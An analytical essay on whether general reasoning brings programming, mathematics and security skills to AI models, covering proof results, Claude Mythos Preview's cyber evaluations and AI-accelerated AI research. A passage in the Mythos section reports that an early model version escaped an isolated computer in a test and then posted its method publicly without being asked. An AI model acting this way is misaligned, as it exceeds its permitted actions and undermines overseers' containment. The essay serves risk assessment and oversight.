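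Leech and colleagues report that the 7/8 result has a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI has also checked. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function, so it is unlikely to differ from the claimed result. Number theorists have also worked through the argument, and one of them, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, told Quanta Magazine that it was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". In *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, kwnorton reports that in late October Dunn believed a second manuscript, which proves a weaker boundary of 11/12, was correct. People had edited that manuscript to make it easier to read. OpenAI says that it didn't produce the zeta results by its standard procedure, so the average of three hours doesn't show how much work they took.

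On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that its steps are valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The full hypothesis implies the 7/8 result for the zeta function, but OpenAI's argument for that result could still contain a mistake.

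Alpöge's proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone, because he supplied some of the main ideas. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says that he guided the work to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

### What "general-purpose" establishes

A developer might call a model general-purpose because it accepts any kind of request. The term can also mean that nobody wrote a strategy for the model to use in a particular field, whereas OpenAI's researchers wrote one for o1-ioi. A model can be general-purpose in either sense and still have been trained heavily in the field, so the label isn't enough to show that it gained its ability without targeted training.

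OpenAI's description of the unit distance model doesn't rule out such training either. Suppose a laboratory trains a model by reinforcement learning on a million problems, of which 40% are mathematics, 40% programming and the rest everything else. Nobody has trained this model specifically for mathematics, so it fits OpenAI's description. Yet it has practised on 400,000 mathematics problems, more than eight times as many as the model that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics alone. This mixture is invented, but developers have good reason to favour mathematics and programming, because answers in both are easy to check.

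OpenAI hasn't claimed otherwise. It says its general-purpose models can keep a long argument coherent and connect distant ideas, and it expects these abilities to be useful in biology, engineering and other fields. The claim under test is the reverse, that general reasoning would bring programming and mathematical ability on its own. In October OpenAI described the model only as an "internal frontier model", not as general-purpose.

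These models do show that one system can excel at mathematics, programming and much else. OpenAI and Google found it worthwhile to improve a single general model, and it surpassed the specialists, although *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* had argued that a specialist might be so much cheaper to build that developers would prefer it. Training in many subjects therefore doesn't prevent a model from reaching the top in these two, and the transfer from mathematics to programming in several of the earlier experiments suggests that it may help.

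But one model could have both abilities because it trained on both subjects. We could credit general reasoning if the abilities grew without that training, or at least if the model reasoned equally well where training data is scarce. Understanding AI suggests that current models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, their mathematical ability comes more from training in mathematics than from general reasoning.

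The claim is partly Yudkowsky's. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. This is a worrying prediction about what developers can achieve by training on tasks with checkable results, but it doesn't require a model to gain mathematical or programming ability without practice.

### What the laboratories could disclose

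OpenAI disclosed some information about how its model produced the unit distance proof, but nothing about the training data. The historian Rodrigo Ochigame, quoted by Simanaitis (2026), was therefore a little too harsh in complaining that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the methods, human-written prompts, training data or computation behind the proof. OpenAI published a shortened version of the model's chain of thought and reported how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. For the October release, it published an estimate of the average computation, the number of problems attempted, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Leech and colleagues found prompts for the same ten.

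Companies have commercial reasons to keep such details private, and Google waited more than a year after announcing AlphaProof's results before publishing its methods. Outsiders can now read how AlphaProof learned mathematics, but they have only brief descriptions of the general models that replaced it. UC San Diego's *The Leiden Declaration provides a framework for human-centered math research* describes an attempt by mathematicians, prompted partly by such secrecy, to set standards for the use of AI in their field.

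A laboratory could tell readers much more without releasing its training data by publishing the share of mathematics and code in pretraining and the number of reinforcement learning problems in each subject. The unit distance proof would be strong evidence that mathematical ability can arise without targeted training if that share were 1%, but almost no evidence if it were 50%. An outside auditor could confirm the figures without making the details public.

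Shares alone can't show how much the mathematics contributed, because a small amount of training can have a large effect, as it did for LIMO. To measure that, a developer would have to train two copies of the same base model by reinforcement learning. One copy would get the usual mixture, and the other would get the same number of problems, with all the mathematics and programming replaced by other checkable tasks, such as puzzles and questions about science or law. The developer would then test both copies on new problems in mathematics and programming, and on reasoning that involves neither. If the second copy did nearly as well as the first, general reasoning practice would explain most of the gain from reinforcement learning. If it matched the first at other reasoning but did much worse in mathematics and programming, that would be strong evidence against the claim that general reasoning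 brings those abilities on its own.

This test would be expensive to run on a frontier model, but researchers could run it on a smaller one without any laboratory's permission. OLMo 3's training data is public, so they could repeat its reinforcement learning without the mathematics and code.

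## Claude Mythos Preview and skills that were not a training target

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post by Anthropic researchers, says: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." It describes them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

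Some retellings of this statement claim more than Carlini and colleagues did. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks. The two claims differ because a model could practise some security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, without anyone intending to make it good at attacking software.

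Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model and its tests, doesn't repeat the statement in its account of the training or its chapter on security. It describes the training data only as a mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and data generated by other models.

### How good the model was

Attacking software requires skill at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use, and at writing exploits, which are programs that use those flaws. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, was already good at finding flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model found more than 500 previously unknown ones in open-source software, using standard tools and no special instructions. But it could hardly ever write an exploit by itself.

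*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides independent measurements. AISI has tracked the security skills of AI models since 2023. Its hardest tests at the time were two simulated attacks on computer networks. The main one has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The first four rows of the table are Anthropic's results, and the last two are AISI's.

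| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Mild crashes caused, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | About 250–275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers of a program in the same test | 0 | 10 |
| Known flaws reproduced from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step simulation | 16 | 22 |
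| Simulation completed | 0 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Many of the 181 exploits were similar. In a version of the Firefox test with 250 attempts, Anthropic found that almost every successful run used the same two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than older models when the researchers removed those two flaws. It could use four different flaws in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test also left out some of the browser's normal defences.

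AISI's simulations were also easier than real attacks. Nobody was defending the networks, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed to finish the second simulation, which involves industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computers.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. The older version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a gap of this size wouldn't be unusual even between two equally good versions. But the newer version also completed the second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that one before.

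The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index to see how unusual these results were. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that the newer version, the one Anthropic gave to its partners, was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

Most of the tests in that index measure how well a model writes exploits, and Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. In May, 21 large organisations recorded more than three times as many serious vulnerabilities as in a typical month of 2025. But Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million of free use to the search for vulnerabilities, and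 older models with the same budget might have found many of them.

### Whether general ability explains it

Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, it doesn't show that general reasoning produces programming ability. Anthropic lists code first among the causes, and developers train models heavily on code. Finding a vulnerability usually requires reading a program closely enough to notice what its author missed. Carlini and colleagues point out that the improvements that help the model exploit a flaw also help it repair one. This is transfer from programming to the closely related skill of security, not from general reasoning to programming.

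The model almost certainly also had material on security to learn from. Programmers publish reports of past flaws with the code that fixes them, as well as problems and solutions from security competitions. One of the tests in the table consists of 1,507 past flaws in open-source projects. The case therefore can't support the claim that a skill can emerge without exposure to relevant material, though it could support the claim that a skill can emerge without targeted training.

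To guard against contamination, Carlini and colleagues had the model look for flaws that nobody had reported, since it couldn't have memorised those. One of the flaws it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. This rules out recall of that flaw, but the model may still have learned what to look for from thousands of similar ones.

AI researcher Beren (2026) offers a rival explanation in his blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*. He suspects that Anthropic trained the model directly on security tasks by reinforcement learning. He argues that such tasks suit this training almost perfectly, because there is plenty of software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic already had most of the necessary equipment from training its models to write software. He also notes that the gains were huge in security, substantial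 in software repair and smaller in most other areas, as he would expect from targeted training. He says he is speculating and has no inside information, and he doesn't mention Anthropic's statement that it didn't explicitly train for these skills.

The uneven gains are weaker evidence than they look, because a general improvement can also produce a jump in one skill. Small gains per step compound when every step has to be right, as with the digits of GPT-3's sums. In an attack with 32 independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% would raise the chance of completing it from 3% to 52%, while results on short tasks would improve much less.

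Anthropic's earlier work complicates its account. The company had also called the security skills of previous models "byproducts". It then assigned a small research team to make Claude better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities, which led to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Anthropic reused that work for Mythos Preview, or trained the new model on data generated by Sonnet 4.5, then part of the new model's skill came from targeted training. Anthropic could still truthfully say that it hadn't explicitly trained the model to write exploits.

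While training the next model it released, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" its security skills, meaning to hold them down while other abilities improved. According to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but about the same at security. In Yudkowsky's example of blue and red cars, developers would have to add something special to keep an AI from having both skills. Anthropic tried to add something like this, and the result suggests that developers can partly separate security from general ability. But the company didn't report how well the experiments worked, and Opus 4.7 may have stayed level at security simply because its general gains were small.

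Outsiders can't settle the question, because they can't inspect the training data. Anthropic could test its own account with the copies of the model it saved during training. If exploit writing improved in step with ordinary programming before the model had practised any security tasks, the by-product explanation would be well supported. If it jumped only after security tasks appeared in training, Beren would be right.

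### Forecasting unplanned abilities

A developer that trains a model for a skill knows to test for it. If skills also arise as by-products, nobody can list in advance everything a new model will be able to do, and some of the skills missing from the list could be dangerous.

Mythos Preview is a mild example of this problem. Anthropic may not have aimed for the skill, but it had published tests of its models' security skills since at least 2025, so it knew to test for it. It hadn't expected the model to be so good. The problem would be much harder with an ability that nobody had thought to measure.

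One reply to the worry is that such gains are gradual, so developers can forecast them from related skills, and there is good evidence for this. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in 2023 models could do security tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically need ten years' experience. Anthropic had earlier reported that models without special security training could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers if they had extra tools.

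AISI also measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon for security tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using data from METR, a research non-profit, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. These rates are close enough that someone who followed only programming could have predicted the pace of progress in security fairly well.

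In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that Mythos Preview should have been above the trend because it was larger than Anthropic's earlier models and also benefited from the usual progress over time. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the old trend would have produced an equally good model around November 2026.

However, the trend kept changing. In November 2025, AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, while a doubling time of 4.7 months gives a factor of 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether a new trend had begun. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tests had become too easy to show the limit of its ability.

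Forecasting also depends on how finely researchers measure progress, as did the dispute over whether GPT-3's abilities appeared suddenly. A month before Mythos Preview, the best Claude model almost never wrote a working exploit, and a success rate near zero gives no trend to extend. Measuring partial progress gives more warning. Mild crashes roughly doubled between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, while complete takeovers went from none to ten. In AISI's simulation, the average number of steps completed rose by about a third, while complete attacks went from none to three. Forecasting therefore works best for skills that researchers already measure in small increments, and it can't replace searching for skills that nobody measures yet.

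### Testing, thresholds and restricted access

If developers can't predict every ability, they need to test for more than the ones they trained. But the system card reports that Mythos Preview got nearly full marks on almost all of Anthropic's existing security tests, so the company switched to testing whether it could find new flaws in real software. Even a hard test shows only the minimum a model can do. In AISI's simulations, the model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens might get better results. Developers also need to repeat the tests, because the newer version of the same model could do things that the older one couldn't.

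Testing before release may also come too late, because a developer's own staff use a model first. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Early signs of strong general ability had worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour safety review first, which it had never done for a model before. It later acknowledged that when it allowed internal use, it hadn't understood how much risk the early versions posed. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of an isolated computer and message the researcher running the test. It did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic's automated tests had missed this kind of behaviour because they didn't reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which it occurred.

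Many AI companies also set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise to take extra precautions. Anthropic's are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The system card assesses the model under that policy for risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Security isn't a separate category. Anthropic chose to withhold the model, which it states the policy did not require. This was probably the right decision, but a company under more commercial pressure might have released the model, and no rule would have stopped it.

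A list of thresholds covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. A trigger that doesn't name a skill could partly fix this. Anthropic's policy already has a weak one, which requires the company to publish a new discussion of risk whenever it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Anthropic also combines hundreds of tests into an overall index, which showed its models recently improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts. A developer could commit to searching more widely for unexpected skills whenever such an index rises unusually fast.

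The third precaution is to restrict who can use a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Its members include large technology, security and financial companies, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was also preparing a comparable model for a small group of companies, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that OpenAI later offered GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals.

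Anthropic also prepared for wider access by releasing a weaker model, Opus 4.7, to the public with safeguards that detect and block high-risk security requests (Help Net Security, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*). If the safeguards failed, the damage would be smaller than with Mythos Preview, and the company could improve them before releasing a more capable model.

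Restricting access mainly gives defenders time to fix vulnerabilities. When Anthropic announced the model, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of those it had found. But the delay may be short. GPT-5.5 soon came close to the early version of Mythos Preview, and Beren expects that people could train openly available models to a similar level within a year. Restriction also works only if the developer notices the skill before release. If Anthropic had tested only the skills it trained for, it might have released Mythos Preview to everyone.

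## AI models that write the code for AI research

A developer that keeps a model from the public can still use it in-house, and much of that use is writing software for the next model. That is why forecasters pay more attention to programming and mathematics than to skills such as translation. People build AI systems by writing programs that prepare data, run training and score the results, and they use mathematics to design training methods and interpret experiments. Unlike an excellent AI translator, which would change one industry, an excellent AI programmer might speed up the development of every later AI system.

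### The intelligence explosion

In a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

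Good's machine can program because he defined it as better than people at everything. His argument therefore doesn't show whether a general reasoner would pick up programming, whether a system that was good only at programming could start the process, or how large each step would be.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for connecting rapid gains with general intelligence. If different fields share subproblems, an AI that gets better at those subproblems improves in many fields at once, so each improvement is worth more. If an AI can change its own algorithms more deeply than learning changes a brain, this ability is already a kind of general ability, because the AI can use it to acquire other abilities.

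But he also points out that the feared acceleration could happen even if general reasoning didn't bring programming ability with it. An AI could overtake people just by running much faster on many more computers, without any better way of reasoning. Or an AI with specialised programming skill might build itself one new specialised ability after another, more easily than evolution can add a new area to the brain. Its abilities would then grow explosively even if the fields they covered had little in common.

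### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Whether progress accelerates depends on how each improvement affects the next. Suppose a developer's models improve by 10 points on some scale in the first year, and each later year's improvement is r times the previous year's.

| r | Improvement in years 1 to 5 | Total after 5 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 | 74 | 260 |
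| 1 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 | 34 | 45 |

Growth accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. At r = 0.8, the total stays below 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points however long the developer continues.

Two things pull r in opposite directions. Better models make research more productive, but the easy improvements run out, so the next one takes more work. In the simplest version,

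r = (how many times as productive research becomes) / (how many times as much work the next point takes)

If this year's models make research 1.5 times as productive and the next point takes 1.3 times as much work, r is 1.5 divided by 1.3, or about 1.15. If the next point takes 1.6 times as much work, r is about 0.94. AI can therefore speed up research considerably while progress still slows. Developers also add staff and computers every year, which can hide this slowdown. The loop sustains itself only if progress would keep accelerating without those additions.

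Faster programming may also raise research productivity less than one would expect, because programming is only part of research. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up as

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

where p is the share of the original time that the accelerated part took, and k is how many times faster that part has become. If programming took 60% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even instant programming would give only 2.5.

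Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that a later study of Anthropic's workforce found that AI agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions used to set up and supervise AI rose from 10% to 22% between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

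### How much of the code Claude writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its programming tool Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. The figure is probably slightly low, because the tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines.

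Anthropic's leaders have said that AI writes 90% or more of the company's code, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned an early version of the 90% claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

Claude's share of the lines of code doesn't measure its share of the work. An engineer might spend a morning deciding what a program should do, then have Claude write it in ten minutes, and Claude would be credited with all 500 lines. The total number of lines has the same weakness. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, reached about five times their level of six months earlier, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech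 Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

Staff estimates don't settle the matter either. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes this increase in output from a fourfold speed-up of labour, in which AI would help as much as having everyone think, meet and write code four times as fast. It calls a speed-up that large very unlikely. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, had already found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

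### How much of the research AI can do

Claude performs best in experiments where someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

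Claude agents have also carried out a whole research project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

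Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

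Anthropic created an R&D Automation Index to track all of its research. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic says that AI "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

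"Leads" is weaker than it sounds, since a person still sets the task and oversees it. The ratings also involve judgement, and Anthropic used its own models to make them from Slack messages and other internal records.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it is "making strong progress" toward this, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

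The laboratories made all these measurements themselves. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited Anthropic's code figures, which the company published days after filing to go public. A company about to sell shares benefits from looking productive. But Anthropic also has a reason to play down any acceleration, because it has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI speeds up its progress enough.

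### Whether models are improving faster

Engineers can write far more code without the next model improving any sooner. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. It had become less confident that AI had not doubled its pace, because its most concrete tests were too easy to register further gains, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 likewise found that AI had not caused a sustained doubling. The card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

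From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had recently reported 1.7 times, and that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

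| Measure at Anthropic | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 |
| Output with Mythos Preview against no AI, staff estimates, March 2026 | About 4 |
| Productivity with the best internal model against no AI, informal staff polls, October 2026 | About 12 |
| Growth in benchmark scores, since October 2025 against before | 1.9 |

These rows have different baselines, but we would expect the gap from Amdahl's law. Large gains in one person's output turn into a much smaller gain for the company. METR considered the informal polls very weak evidence.

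METR was confident that faster growth in computing didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. On this simple calculation, METR's finding is compatible with the Opus 5.5 card, because the pace has doubled but AI alone hasn't doubled it.

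The estimate is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. The benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, where progress may be faster than in ordinary work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. He also promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

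METR is at least more independent than Anthropic. It takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also read a private version of the August risk report, which was less reassuring than the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

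The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because of Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy's threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it only plausible that they had crossed the threshold. METR is cautious partly because it thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case doubling that rate would not double the fastest sustained rate.

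None of these figures shows that r is above 1. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes METR's plot of Anthropic's scores over time, where the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. A steeper straight line means progress is faster but still steady. In the earlier example, the models would go from gaining 10 points a year to gaining 20 every year. For the loop to accelerate, the line would have to keep getting steeper, and one year of data is too little to tell whether it will.

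There are hints that AI's acceleration of AI research might compound. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time and saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that forecast. Cotra explicitly assumes that the acceleration compounds in her own extrapolation, which reaches superintelligence within a year.

Others are more sceptical. A September 2026 paper led by Tom Cunningham found that the loop wasn't yet self-sustaining, which could be true even with a large speed-up if each further improvement is also getting harder. In the same month, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's assessment, published after both, counters the claim that there is no acceleration at Anthropic, but it doesn't refute the view that the loop can't yet sustain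 itself.

### Whether developers could withhold programming ability

A developer who feared this loop might want a model that is useful for law or medicine but can't help build its successor. If models learn to program only from training on programs, the developer could leave that training out. But if programming ability follows from general reasoning, the developer would have to weaken the model's reasoning or find a way to suppress the skill.

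Under the no-exposure reading, removing all code from the training data would not be enough to stop a capable model from programming, because it could work out how to program from a description of the language. But models struggle with esoteric languages even when the manual is in the prompt, which suggests that removing code would still hold them back considerably, at least for now.

If models can learn to program without targeted training, a developer who wanted to prevent this would have to filter code out of the pretraining data as well as skip programming exercises in post-training. Aryabumi's experiments suggest that filtering out code would make the model somewhat worse at reasoning in English. Training on mathematics might still strengthen whatever programming ability remained, as it did for Nvidia's models, so the developer might have to restrict mathematics too. A model without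 either skill would be much less useful to scientists and engineers.

If general reasoning makes programming easier to learn, a developer that left programming out of a model's training might not be able to stop the model from gaining the skill later. Anyone able to train the model further could teach it to program, and a good reasoner would need relatively few examples. Talkie learned to fix a few real bugs from recorded repair sessions, although its pretraining text came almost entirely from before computers. The developer would therefore have to control who could fine-tune the model, even among its own staff.

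A developer could also try to suppress programming after a model had learned it, as Anthropic tried to limit security skills in Opus 4.7. This would probably be harder, because programming is a much broader skill. Many customers pay for a model mainly to write code, while attacks on software are a small part of what a model does for its users.

Developers have deliberately trained AI models to program. OpenAI built Codex for programming, Meta used a larger share of code in Llama 3's training data than in Llama 2's, and laboratories now train models on programming problems with reinforcement learning. Anthropic sells a programming tool and tests how well each new model can speed up AI training. The programming ability that now accelerates AI research came from years of this work, so we don't need general reasoning to explain it.

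Developers can therefore choose whether to continue the loop, but no single company can stop it alone. A developer that gave up its models' programming ability would lose customers and a research tool, while its competitors kept both. Anthropic similarly argues that a pause in development by one laboratory would mainly change who was in front. It says it would expect to slow down only if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

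General reasoning may matter more for the part of research that people still do. Developers can train a model to program because tests show whether a program works, but it may take months to learn whether a research question was worth asking. Anthropic suggests that "research taste", the judgement of which problems matter and which results to trust, may be another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. If so, they might acquire it largely through practice at programming and running experiments, even though developers had deliberately trained only the skills they could check.
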